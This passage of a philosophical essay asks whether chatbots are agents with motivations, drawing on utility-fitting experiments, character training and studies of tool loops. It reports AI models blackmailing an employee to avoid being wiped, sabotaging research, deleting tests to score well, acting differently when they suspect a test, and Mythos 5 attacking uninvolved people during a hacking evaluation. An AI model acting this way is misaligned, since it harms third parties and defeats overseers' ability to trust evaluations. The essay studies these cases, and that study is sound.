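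Current chatbots combine the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning, which comes later and changes the same weights. Even when the reward is for a single reply, reinforcement learning can teach a model to choose tokens for their effects. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher Sripada uses the example of a puzzle in which Julia has two sisters and a brother, Martin. Asked how many sisters Martin has, a model writes out its reasoning, including that there are three girls in total, before answering "three". That line may earn no reward of its own, but training can reinforce it because it makes the right answer more likely.

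Butlin has since written about chatbots. According to the teaching slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, he regards chatbots without further training as borderline agents, since they may be able to learn systematically from the text in the context window. He counts chatbots trained by reinforcement learning as agents, with the reservation that developers train them on single prompts rather than conversations.

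The reservation matters because, within a single reply, a token affects only the rest of the reply. When training covers a whole conversation, as in Wu and colleagues' experiment, the model's later inputs include a real or simulated user's responses. Developers also increasingly train models on tasks with many steps, such as repairing a program, where the reward depends on whether the program works at the end. A model can then learn to run a test that shows where the fault is, even though the test itself fixes nothing. Training of this kind meets Butlin's condition much more clearly.

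Butlin points out that not all of an agent's outputs are actions, so some of what such a chatbot writes may not be an action. It may complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" entirely because of pretraining, but ask a clarifying question because asking led to higher rewards. Since both kinds of training changed the same weights, it can be hard to say how much each contributed to a particular output.

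### Forward search and acting for reasons

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) assumes that agency takes a range of forms. He argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that some of them can also do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. The systems in this second group use a model of their environment for forward search, which means working out where different actions would lead before choosing one.

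DQN does not do this. It picks the move with the highest estimated value, and that estimate comes from past training. A system with a model of its environment can instead work out that one move leads to a locked door and another to a key, and pick the second for that reason. Butlin's earlier paper describes R-Max, a simple system of this kind. It learns one table of where each action leads and another of how much reward each situation gives, then uses them to calculate the best sequence of actions.

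Wu and colleagues' training software searched through possible conversations, and the model learned from this search. The finished model can produce a question without first simulating the user's answer, so in this respect it is more like DQN. To use forward search itself, a chatbot would have to predict how the user would respond to each possible reply, evaluate the results, and choose its reply accordingly. Butlin suggested in 2022 that a chatbot built on a language model could be good at the prediction step, because language models learn to predict what people say next.

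Many chatbots now write out reasoning before they reply. Suppose a chatbot writes that a guess would be wrong half the time and that a question would settle the matter, and it asks the question for that reason. It is then doing something close to forward search. But the written reasoning might have little influence on the reply. Researchers could test this by altering the reasoning and seeing whether the reply changes to match, which is similar to how they tested the Othello network.

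### Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's threshold

Butlin's view concerns how a system came to behave as it does. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil are more interested in what an individual system goes on to learn. They start from people and higher animals and try to say what makes these agents, without assuming that an agent has to be alive or conscious. On their model, three factors always influence what an agent does:

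- its accessible history, which is what this particular individual has learned and achieved;
- its adaptive repertoire, which is the set of ways it can interact with its environment, and which it can extend;
- its external environment.

The agent's actions change these factors in turn. An agent must also be able to develop new goals while pursuing its original ones. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns from others to crack food open with a stone may then try to crack open all sorts of other objects.

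Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded in 2024 that language models were not agents yet, but two existing systems each had part of what was needed. One was a simulated town in which a language model ran the characters. The software recorded what each character did and saw, picked out the relevant memories, and used them to plan the character's day. When one character organised a Valentine's Day party, others heard about it and changed their plans. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil accept that these characters fit their model inside the simulation, although the characters sometimes retrieved the wrong memory or made up details.

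The other system, Coscientist, could search the web, read technical documents, run code and control equipment in a real chemistry laboratory. But it had only those four tools, and it returned to its initial state after each experiment. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil thought that a system should be considered a potential agent if it had Coscientist's access to the world, a memory like the characters', and the ability to adapt its tools. They expected that systems meeting their conditions might already exist by the time their article came out.

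Later chatbots come closer. A chatbot with stored memories has a different history from other copies of the same model. One that works on software can extend its repertoire by writing a small program to help with a task and saving it to use again. New goals are the hardest to judge. A chatbot asked to repair a website may set itself the goal of installing a missing component, but it drops this goal when the job is finished. It would be closer to the monkey if it recorded that the component often goes missing and began to check for it on other jobs without being told.

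Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also object that people prescribe what chatbots learn and how they learn it. This alone cannot rule out agency, because their own model allows a designer to supply a system's initial goals, just as evolution supplies an animal's. On their model, agency depends on whether the individual's experience then adds to those goals. An ordinary chatbot with no memory between conversations does badly by this standard, but the 2024 verdict may no longer hold for a chatbot with memory and tools.

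### Does it matter that the weights are fixed?

Butlin thinks that a system that becomes an agent through training remains one when the training ends. He is somewhat attracted to the view that an agent must still be able to learn, but prefers to define agents as things that perform actions, and actions as outputs with the right kind of cause. If DQN learned a move because it led to higher scores, this still explains the move after engineers have fixed its weights. For the same reason, Butlin holds that a system becomes an agent gradually during training, as learning comes to explain more of what it does.

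One could instead consider only what happens inside a system when it acts, not its history. Butlin replies that this would make it hard to tell AlexNet from DQN, since neither does much reasoning about any particular output. The reply is less effective against a definition that requires results to come back to the system, because DQN meets that condition even after training and AlexNet does not.

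One could also argue that finished learning is not enough. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) criticise their field for treating learning as finding the solution to a task "rather than adaptation". A chatbot with fixed weights has such a solution. If users began to answer its clarifying questions with nonsense, asking would no longer help, but the chatbot would still ask at the start of every new conversation, just as a thermostat would keep turning on a heater that cooled the room. More training would correct the chatbot, but a redesign would also correct the thermostat.

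But unlike the thermostat, the chatbot could change its behavior before anyone retrained it. If a user gave two useless answers to its questions, it might stop asking and make its best guess, because the failed attempts are in its context window. With stored memories, it might not ask her next time either. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin mentions experiments on "algorithm distillation", in which a network of the type used in chatbots linked rewards to its earlier actions and acted differently as a result. The rewards were part of the network's input sequence, so it could respond to them without any change in its weights.

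A system passes the feedback test if the results of its actions change what it does. A deployed chatbot can pass because of what happens in its context window. The clearest cases are those in which it can use tools, because an error message or a failed software test gives it information about what its last command did. Some philosophers object that a language model, unlike an animal, is unaffected by its own activity, but the test requires only a change in what the system does. A chatbot's past training is better evidence of why it asks a question than of whether it is adapting now.

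The test also does not require the change to be permanent. Some people with brain damage can no longer form lasting memories, but they can still notice that they have taken a wrong turn and go back, or rephrase a remark that somebody has misunderstood.

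## Does a chatbot have motivations?

Suppose a programmer asks a chatbot that can edit and run code to repair a program that fails a test. The chatbot reads the code, changes a line, reruns the test, and repeats this until the test passes. It behaves as if it wanted something, but it is hard to say what. It may want the test to pass because the programmer asked, or it may want to help her more generally. It may want to predict text well or earn a high reward, because its developers trained it to do so. Or it may be playing a character who wants to help, as an actor plays a doctor.

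In some circumstances these motivations would lead to different behaviour.

| Possible motivation | What a chatbot with this motivation would do about the failing test |
|---|---|
| Predicting the next token | Write whatever makes the next token easiest to predict, whether or not it repairs anything |
| Earning reward | Get the result that a grader would score highest, even by deleting the test |
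| Being helpful | Repair the program, and tell the programmer if it can't |
| The wishes of a character | Repair the program if the character is a diligent assistant, or sabotage it if the character is a villain |
| The goal the user has just set | Get the test to pass, then stop |

A motivation must also steer the system. Something that shaped a chatbot during training may not be a state the chatbot now works towards.

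### Stable dispositions to act

Goldstein and Levinstein say that, on nearly every theory, desires involve robust dispositions to act. They therefore ask whether a chatbot's behaviour is stable enough that goals best explain it.

*Are Chatbots, Word Processors and Robot Vacuum Cleaners Artificial Agents?* argues that it doesn't matter that a chatbot acts mostly by writing, since a person who could act only through text could still want things. It finds some signs of planning in experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to share a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. An early version of ChatGPT tended to make higher offers if it had already played the recipient. Coding agents provide stronger evidence, since they divide a task into parts, often write out a plan, and try something else when a step fails.

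Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious objection. They cite Murray Shanahan and others, who have noted that slightly rewording a question can make a language model behave very differently. A goal is supposed to explain why a system reaches the same result in different ways. If every rephrasing of a request changes the result, the system may not have a goal.

*Are Chatbots, Word Processors and Robot Vacuum Cleaners Artificial Agents?* sketches two ways a chatbot could have motivations despite being inconsistent across conversations. One is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own desires. A chatbot that plays chess on Tuesday has no interest in the poetry it wrote on Monday, but its moves make sense if it wants to win. The other is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, drives all the conversations. A chatbot that contradicts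 itself would then be telling people what they want to hear, and its inconsistency would be evidence of lying.

The first reply fits a representation-based definition well, because the definition does not require a motivation to last. List's desire for tea is a real desire even if it is gone in ten minutes. The second reply needs more support, because pleasing the user is such a vague goal that it could explain almost anything a chatbot writes. Attributing this goal to a chatbot would have to lead to a more specific prediction, for example that the chatbot will give up a correct answer when a user objects.

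Pretraining, later training, the developer's instructions and the user's request all influence a chatbot at once, even within one conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein draw on the philosopher Raphaël Millière, who argues that current training methods produce only shallow tendencies. If so, a chatbot's apparent goals may be a mix of competing tendencies rather than a coherent set of desires. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open.

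### Predicting text and earning reward

Predicting the next token is the easiest candidate motivation to rule out. A chatbot that wanted its predictions to come true could write the same word over and over, since it would soon be almost certain of what came next, but chatbots answer the question instead.

A language model has the weights it has because training adjusted them to reduce prediction error, much as people like sugar because liking it helped their ancestors reproduce. People who eat sugar are not usually trying to reproduce, so the way a model was trained does not show that it is motivated to reduce prediction error.

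Reward, like prediction, shaped the chatbot's weights during training, and nobody calculates it in an ordinary conversation. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn against confusing the system that scores a model's replies in training with the model's own values. But reward is harder to rule out as a motivation than prediction is, because a model could learn what graders look for, represent it, and aim at it even when no grader is present. Such a model would have a motivation in the full sense.

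Deleting the failing test would be weak evidence that the chatbot is aiming for a good score, because a chatbot that took the programmer's request too literally might do the same. It would be better evidence if the chatbot behaved differently when the grader changed but the request didn't. If it deleted tests only when it had reason to think nobody would check, its goal would more plausibly be a good score, or at least the appearance of good work, than carrying out the request.

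### Fitting a utility to choices

Another approach is to ask a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes and see whether its choices are consistent with each other. Mazeika and colleagues did this with 23 language models and 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", a 10% fall in global poverty, and Japan granting citizenship to some AIs. Each question asked which of two outcomes the model would prefer, and the model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the two options.

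From these answers they calculated a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more the model prefers that outcome. Because a model does not always give the same answer, they treated each utility as varying randomly around an average μ with a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then

*P*(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It turns a gap of zero into a probability of 0.5 and a large gap into a probability close to 1. A computer searches for the values of μ and σ² that best match the observed choices.

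Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model chooses $500,000 over a kayak 88% of the time and a kayak over a horse 58% of the time. For simplicity, assume the two variances in every pair add up to 1. Since Φ(1.2) is about 0.88 and Φ(0.2) is about 0.58, the money is 1.2 above the kayak and the kayak is 0.2 above the horse. That puts the money 1.4 above the horse, and Φ(1.4) is about 0.92, so the model should choose the money over the horse 92% of the time when it is first asked to compare them. If it chooses the horse half the time, no single scale of this kind fits its choices.

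Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted utilities predicted choices better in larger models. They also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Coin tosses would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles, but the rate in the largest models was below 1%.

The preferences also carried over to questions without a list of options. For example, the researchers asked models which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

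### Wording and order

The order of the options sometimes decided the answer. When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, OpenAI's GPT-4o picked option "A", whether that was the money or the car. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick "B" when it had no firm preference between the two options.

Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. GPT-4o chose the money in either position when they raised the sum to $10,000, and chose the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Across many models, the utilities predicted other choices much better when the researchers averaged the results from the two orders, which turns a habit of answering "A" into a 50–50 preference.

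This is a reasonable interpretation of close choices. A shopper who wants soup but doesn't care which of two identical tins she gets may always take the one on the left. But averaging would also improve the predictions if the models had a bias towards one letter that only a strong preference could overcome. In either case, a particular close choice may depend only on the position of the option.

Changing the wording made less difference. In GPT-4o and a smaller version, the utilities stayed similar when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question, changed the labels of the options, or put the question after a long software task. This counts against the charge that the utilities are unstable, at least for answers to simple questions in two related models. However, a few outcomes can still change a lot when the correlation across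 hundreds of them is high.

A stable ranking may not be a motivation. A chatbot cannot paddle a kayak or spend $500,000, so when it ranks the money above the kayak, it may only be representing what people usually want. A market researcher could produce an equally consistent ranking of baby foods without wanting any of them.

Mazeika and colleagues also found evidence of utilities inside the models. They trained linear probes on the models' activity, and in larger models these probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. As with geography, a successful probe does not show that the information influences the model's behavior.

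### The wishes of a character

One of the researchers' own comparisons suggests that the method measures the preferences of whichever character the model is playing. They told a language model to impersonate American politicians, with instructions such as "You are Joe Biden", and asked it to choose between policies. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. Changing a few words in the instruction made the same weights produce the preferences of political opponents.

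On a role-play account, a chatbot's ordinary preferences also belong to a character it plays. A language model can write in many voices, and its later training makes it more likely to use one of them, that of a helpful assistant. The assistant's wishes are then no more the model's own than Trump's are when it plays him. If the account is right, the chatbot will act on different wishes when something in the context window suggests a different character.

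*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude models behaved in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI could blackmail an employee who is about to wipe it, because it has read emails showing that he is having an affair. In a similar test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The researchers think the model treated the situation as the beginning of a dramatic story and reverted to how AIs behave in such stories, many of which are science fiction.

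Role play does not rule out motivation, however. An actor playing a murderer has wishes of his own, such as getting through the performance, and he will drop the part if the theatre catches fire. It is uncertain whether a language model has anything comparable behind its characters. But a chatbot's role play can have real effects. If a chatbot with access to somebody's files plays a saboteur, it may delete them. A state that specifies what the character wants and selects commands that bring it about functions as a motivation in the thin sense, even if a different prompt would have produced a different character.

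### Training a character

A chatbot's motivations would depend less on the prompt if developers could give it a lasting character. Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways of doing this. Claude Sonnet 4 initially misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across three kinds of dilemma. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in very similar dilemmas, but the rate fell only to 15%.

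When the examples also included the AI discussing its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. With about 85 million tokens of such examples, it fell to roughly 1%.

The most efficient training used a different kind of situation, in which a user faced the dilemma and asked the AI for advice. The AI gave a thoughtful answer in keeping with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should act and why. Three million tokens of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas. In separate experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not deal specifically with blackmail.

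Advising a user in a chat has little in common with reading a company's emails and deciding what to send. If the training had only linked one kind of situation to one kind of reply, like a doorbell circuit, it should not have changed what the model did with the emails. A general concern for honesty and for other people would explain the model's behaviour in both situations, and Bennett requires this sort of unity before attributing desires. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence. Two models were first trained on documents describing different values and then given identical final training, and they adopted different values. What a model learns from examples of good behaviour therefore depends partly on what it has already learned about the reasons for that behaviour.

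But Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that training of this kind often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. For example, Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on artificial dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anybody in the tests but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. They also found that models trained on the constitution gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?", and that Opus 4.5 still did so. A model can evidently learn what a character values without fully adopting the character.

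Some chatbots are therefore plausibly motivated to be helpful, but only to the extent that helpfulness guides their behavior outside the situations where they learned it. A chatbot that is helpful in conversation but reckless when using tools has, at most, a narrow motivation to be helpful.

### What a chatbot says and what it does

A model may not act on the preferences that researchers infer from its answers to questions. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing AI models' hacking skills when Claude Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic, tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the test. The model had written that these people were simulated. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

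Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined whether better information would have stopped the attack. They took a summary of the model's work up to the moment before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue from the edited summary in a simulation, where its actions could not affect anybody. Separately, they asked it about the target and what the test allowed.

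After about four additions, the model answered more often than not that an attack would do harm and was outside the limits of the test. But it attacked no less often, and with all 16 additions it still attacked in every run. Six of the seven models frequently attacked in circumstances where they answered that an attack would harm real people. The result depended somewhat on the question, since only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions when the researchers simply asked whether the target was real.

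Mythos 5 may have had motivations even though its actions did not match its words. A smoker who says that smoking is deadly and then lights a cigarette still wants the cigarette. His actions are better evidence of what he wants most at that moment than his answer would be if we asked him. By the same reasoning, Mythos 5 was more likely motivated by finishing the task than by avoiding harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar problem, a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task".

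The model's mistakes are further evidence of motivation. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reasons that models gave for their conclusions about the target. For example, Mythos 5 noticed that a software project contained instructions for an AI assistant and inferred that its owner was an AI, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. All the invalid reasons favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated. Errors that always favour carrying on look like wishful thinking, which is possible only if the model wants something.

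Another possible explanation is that models are trained on so many artificial situations that they expect everything to be a simulation. That would also bias their reasoning in one direction without any wish. But it would not explain why Mythos 5 attacked after it had enough information to say, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person. A third possibility is that the model has no single ranking of outcomes. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its training may have carried over better to answering direct questions than to long and difficult tasks.

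When the researchers added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs, so it did not pursue its task unconditionally. Information about harm had no such effect, which suggests that in this setting the model was guided by what it took its task to be.

These findings limit what one can conclude from forced choices. Mazeika and colleagues ask a model what it would prefer, as AISI asked Mythos 5 about its target. Their results may describe very accurately how a model answers such questions but poorly predict what it will do halfway through a long task. They also noticed a discrepancy, though between two kinds of statement rather than between statements and actions. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but the model might deny any such preference if asked directly.

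Good behaviour can be misleading too. Claude Opus 5.5 did much better than earlier models in AISI's experiment. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often reasoned that somebody might be testing it, and models that reason this way generally do not attack. A driver who slows down only for speed cameras has a motive, but it isn't concern for pedestrians. Doing well in evaluations is close to the reward candidate, so these results are some reason to take that candidate seriously. They do not establish it, because a model that suspects a test might also conclude that the target is a trap and that attacking it is not part of the task.

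### Do a machine's goals belong to somebody else?

Even if a chatbot's task guides its behavior, a programmer set that task. In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa argues that the goals of AI systems depend on people in a way that the goals of living things do not. Animals have goals such as survival and reproduction, even if they cannot represent them. An AI system works on a problem that people want to solve. It may set goals for itself, but Popa regards these as sub-goals that serve the ones its designers chose.

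Popa's example is software that monitors a person's mental health. When the information is unclear, the software overestimates the risk of self-harm and bases its advice on that estimate. She argues that to make sense of this, we need to know that the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help, as well as how the software works. She applies the same reasoning to artificial life forms that could reproduce. Their offspring would exist because of the aims of a research project, perhaps because breeding them was cheaper than building each generation.

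One reply is that no agent chooses its first goals. A fox's hunger, for example, comes from evolution. Popa could answer that evolution has no purposes, so the fox's hunger doesn't come from anyone else's aims, whereas the software was made to serve its designers' aims.

But some animals also have urges because of what people wanted. Shepherds bred collies to have the urge to herd because they wanted help with their sheep. A collie that runs round a group of children in a garden still has that urge itself, although the shepherds who bred its ancestors never wanted anybody to herd children. So something can have a goal even if the goal came from outside, and even if someone put it there on purpose.

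The Roomba 980 is a clearer test case because its likely goal is so simple. Popa's argument explains well where the robot's target came from. iRobot's engineers built it to cover floors because people want clean floors, and the owner starts it for the same reason. If the robot damages a carpet, it makes sense to look to the people who designed or used it. But their goal of a clean floor doesn't explain everything the robot does. If its fan blew dust out, the robot would still cover the whole floor, and only the target stored in the robot, covering the floor, would explain why.

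Where a goal came from is thus a separate question from what it does now, and the List–Pettit definition concerns only what it does now. Popa is mainly interested in responsibility, for which the goal's origin matters a great deal. She still accepts that one can ascribe agency to AI systems in a sense that falls short of moral agency.

The same distinction applies to a chatbot, though its goals have a more complicated origin. Neither Mythos 5's developers nor the researchers who gave it the task wanted it to attack uninvolved people. The attack was what Popa would call a sub-goal, but it conflicted with the wishes of everyone who had set the goals above it. This could not have happened if a chatbot's goals were simply those of its makers or users.

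A user's request also works only if something in the chatbot disposes it to act on the request. The words "make the test pass" only appear on the screen in a word processor, but they steer a chatbot because training has disposed it to take up the tasks people give it. The chatbot resembles Franklin and Graesser's imaginary agent whose only drive is to do what George tells it. That drive lasts, while the agent's particular goals change with George's instructions. In a chatbot, the lasting part would be helpfulness, or the character of a helpful assistant, and the current goal would be to repair the program.

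The chatbot's current goal has the right direction of fit for a motivation. When the program fails the test, the chatbot changes the program and normally leaves the request as it is. It also tries different means to the same end, which autocorrection never does. However, its goal is less fixed than the vacuum cleaner's. The robot will try to cover the floor in any house, whatever anybody says to it, while the programmer can replace the chatbot's goal by typing another sentence.

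## Which part of a chatbot would be the agent?

When the programmer types a new sentence, she changes the goal only in her own conversation. The same language model may be helping somebody else plan a wedding at the same time. "The chatbot wants the test to pass" could therefore be a claim about several different things.

| Candidate | What it consists of | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training produced, which are the same in every conversation | Until the company stops using that version |
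| Conversation | The network's processing of one exchange | Until the exchange ends |
| Character | A stable set of traits and values, such as those of a helpful assistant | It may return in other conversations, or give way to another character in the middle of one |
| Product | The model with its software, tools and stored memories | As long as the company runs it |

Philosophers call the choice between such candidates the individuation problem. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe it in *Where is the Mind?* as the problem of saying which processes in a language model belong to the same mind. They point out that even someone who ascribes beliefs to a chatbot only as a useful fiction has to decide what to ascribe them to.

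### The weights

The weights hold everything a model learned in training, but a file of weights on a disk does nothing. The weights allow a network to form inner states that represent particular situations, such as the Othello network's record of the board. These states exist only while the network is processing something.

The philosopher David Chalmers denies that users are talking to the model in this sense. Beckmann and Butlin report three reasons for his view. First, a model is an abstract function that need not ever be run. Second, the model does not change during a conversation, whereas the thing the user is talking to seems to. Third, when computers run the model, it behaves so differently in different conversations that no coherent description fits it.

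Chalmers's point about change means the weights fail the feedback test. His point about behaviour is more open to dispute, because a general goal of being helpful could lead a model to act very differently for different people. But that goal would not explain why the same weights can also produce a convincing villain.

The computers that run the weights at least do something. However, successive messages in one conversation may go to machines in New York, Texas and California, each of which may also be handling many other conversations. In that case, no single machine processes the whole conversation. A machine's behaviour may also be no more consistent than the model's.

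### One conversation

Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users interact with "quasi-agents", which are virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation. They are "quasi" because their behaviour can be interpreted in terms of beliefs and desires, whether or not they really have any. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers's definition of the "thread" that holds a quasi-agent together. A thread is a series of running copies of models, each of which receives the conversation history of the one before it as context. It can continue on different hardware, and even with a different model, as when a company's software sends a hard question to a slower model than the one that answered the last question.

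*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* holds that virtual entities, even those spread over several computers, are as real as everyday ones, but in a different way. It borrows an example from Chalmers, the shopping cart on Amazon's website. Computers around the world implement the cart, but a customer can still put things in it.

A conversation does well on the feedback test because it receives the user's replies and the results of any commands. It can also have a goal, which usually comes from the user's request. The List–Pettit definition sets no minimum lifespan, so a conversation isn't ruled out by lasting only a minute.

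The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that no conversational partner persists through a chat, and he calls the appearance of one the "persisting interlocutor illusion". In his view, only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect the network's run for one token with its run for the next. If he is right, one short-lived process writes a command and another reads the error message, so no single system gets feedback on what it did.

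Beckmann and Butlin reply that the runs share much more than a transcript. As the network processes each token, it stores some intermediate results, and components called attention heads retrieve the relevant ones when it processes later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than the leading commercial ones, the prediction made at token 101 draws on 64,000 links to these stored results (8 heads in each of 80 layers, for each of the 100 earlier tokens). Each link carries 128 numbers.

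Some of this information resembles an intention. In the experiment on rhyming couplets, Claude had to find a rhyme for "grab it". When it had written only "His hunger", the plan to end the line with "rabbit" was in the stored results but not in the text.

Beckmann and Butlin also use this example against Chalmers. Suppose a different model takes over after "His hunger". It cannot use the first model's stored results, so it reads the transcript and calculates its own, and it may end the line with "habit" instead. They conclude that a conversation passed between two models probably contains two minds, one after the other. A representation-based definition supports this conclusion, because it identifies motivations with inner states, and the switch replaces those states. When the same model moves to another computer, it usually has to recalculate its stored results too, but the new results are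 almost identical, so the model still plans to write "rabbit".

Congdon divides conversations much more finely. He expects that two models taking turns to write single tokens would still produce coherent text, although he has not tried it. He suggests that if threads exist at all, they exist at the level of the token. But a system that lasted for only one token could not pass the feedback test, because it would be gone before the effects of that token could come back to it.

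### The character

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks that a chatbot's user is talking to a fictional character. Toohey (2026) summarises his argument in *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word*. If a language model writes a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan, nobody thinks it has created two conscious people. Chiang thinks that nothing fundamental changes if the characters are a helpful chatbot and a user, and a real person types the user's lines.

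Chiang argues about consciousness, but his point could also apply to agency, since the Caesar in the dialogue does not conquer anything. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* replies that fictional characters such as Tolkien's Frodo cannot respond to a reader, whereas a language model responds to what its user writes. That difference is real, but it does not settle whether the character responds or only the system that produces the character does.

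Experiments on the inner activity of language models strengthen the case that the character is the agent. Beckmann and Butlin discuss "persona vectors", patterns of activity that correspond to personality traits. When researchers trained a model further on code with security flaws, it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The training had strengthened a pattern associated with an evil character. Adding this pattern to a model's activity makes the model malicious, and subtracting it suppresses the effect.

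The character also affects what a model seems to prefer. In one study that Beckmann and Butlin describe, a pattern in the model tracked how strongly it preferred a task. With the usual assistant character, the pattern was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email, but with the evil character it was strong for phishing. Another study found that the pattern indicating whether a model represents a claim as true also depends on the character. Both results suggest that motivations, and perhaps some representations, belong to a character rather than to the weights in general.

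The character does less well on feedback. Beckmann and Butlin ran two small experiments on Qwen 3 32B, a model with downloadable weights, using a conversation that gradually leads it to say that it is conscious. In one, they kept the model's activity close to that of the assistant character while it wrote, but did not interfere while it read. While the model read the user's messages, the relevant activity was nearly the same as in an ordinary run. They suggest that the model uses this activity to represent the user while it reads. If so, the character is inactive when the user's feedback arrives, and some larger system has to receive it.

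In the other experiment, they altered the stored results from the model's own earlier messages by about 15%, to make them more like the assistant's, and left the text unchanged. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The original model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the altered one always called itself a "language model". The character therefore seems to return at each turn partly because the network looks up its own earlier activity. These are preliminary results from one model.

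If characters are agents, it is unclear how to count them. On what Beckmann and Butlin call the model-persona view, the helpful assistant is the same mind in every conversation a given model has. Such an agent would have steadier motivations than one that exists in only a single conversation, but if it made a mistake with one user, it would not learn from it in conversations with others. On their instance-persona view, each conversation has its own assistant, which lasts only while that character is active. A new agent could then appear halfway through a conversation and inherit the previous agent's memories.

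Beckmann and Butlin compare this with Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed radically after an iron rod passed through his brain. People who knew him said he was "no longer Gage", but the usual view is that one man lived through the accident. He also kept his memories, just as a conversation keeps its stored results when the character changes. Beckmann and Butlin accept that the comparison counts against the instance-persona view, though they think both views remain serious options. For a definition that requires feedback, the comparison is a good reason to treat the conversation as the agent and the character as the source of its motivations.

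How a model thinks of itself can make a practical difference. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) cites work by Douglas and colleagues, who found that describing a model's identity in different ways can influence its behaviour.

### The tool loop

A chatbot product includes software that connects the model to tools. Suppose a programmer types "The tests fail. Please fix the program", and the fault is in a function that calculates averages.

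1. The software puts her request into the context window, along with a list of the commands available.
2. The model writes a command to run the tests. The network can only produce text, so the software recognises the command and carries it out.
3. The software adds the result to the context window. Eleven tests passed, and one failed because the program divided by zero when it had no numbers to average.
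4. The model writes a command to open the file containing the function, and the software adds the file's contents to the window.
5. The model writes an edit that makes the function return "no data" for an empty list, and the software saves the change.
6. The model runs the tests again, and all twelve pass.
7. The model writes a message to the programmer instead of a command, and the software ends the loop.

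The weights don't change. The loop mainly changes the feedback, because the effects of the model's outputs now come back without anybody reporting them. The programmer could have run each command herself and pasted in the result, and the network would have received the same text. The results would therefore count as feedback even without automation.

The loop gives the model new things to represent, such as the files, but no new ability to represent them. It does not supply a motivation either. If the software were connected to a random command generator instead of the model, it would still carry out the commands and return the results, but nothing would be directing the commands towards a working program. That direction comes from the model and the request. A loop does make a motivation easier to detect, since an observer can see whether the model tries something else when an edit fails.

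In *Frontier AI ethics*, Lazar calls such a system an agent because it can respond to a prompt by deciding whether to use a tool. He also says that these systems have "no mind, no self" and only simulate human agency, because their models learned to predict the next token. These claims are compatible if an "agent" is just something that acts autonomously. List's definition also requires inner states, but a model's training in prediction does not show that it lacks them.

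The whole product has the best memory of the four candidates, because it includes the stored notes. But a product with millions of users pursues a different task for each of them, so it is not much like a single agent. A better candidate is the part that serves one user, including that user's stored notes.

Even this part is a mixture. Lazar describes how developers put filters around a model to block harmful requests and replies, so the model may write something that the product never sends. This doesn't rule out agency on the List–Pettit definition, since a company can be an agent even when one of its departments overrules another. The definition requires that the parts together produce behaviour that fits one set of representations and goals. They do in the example above, since the software carries out the model's commands and reports the results accurately.

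### Waiting for a prompt

Many people deny that a chatbot is an agent because it only answers when somebody prompts it. A word processor also waits for its user, whereas a fox hunts without being told to.

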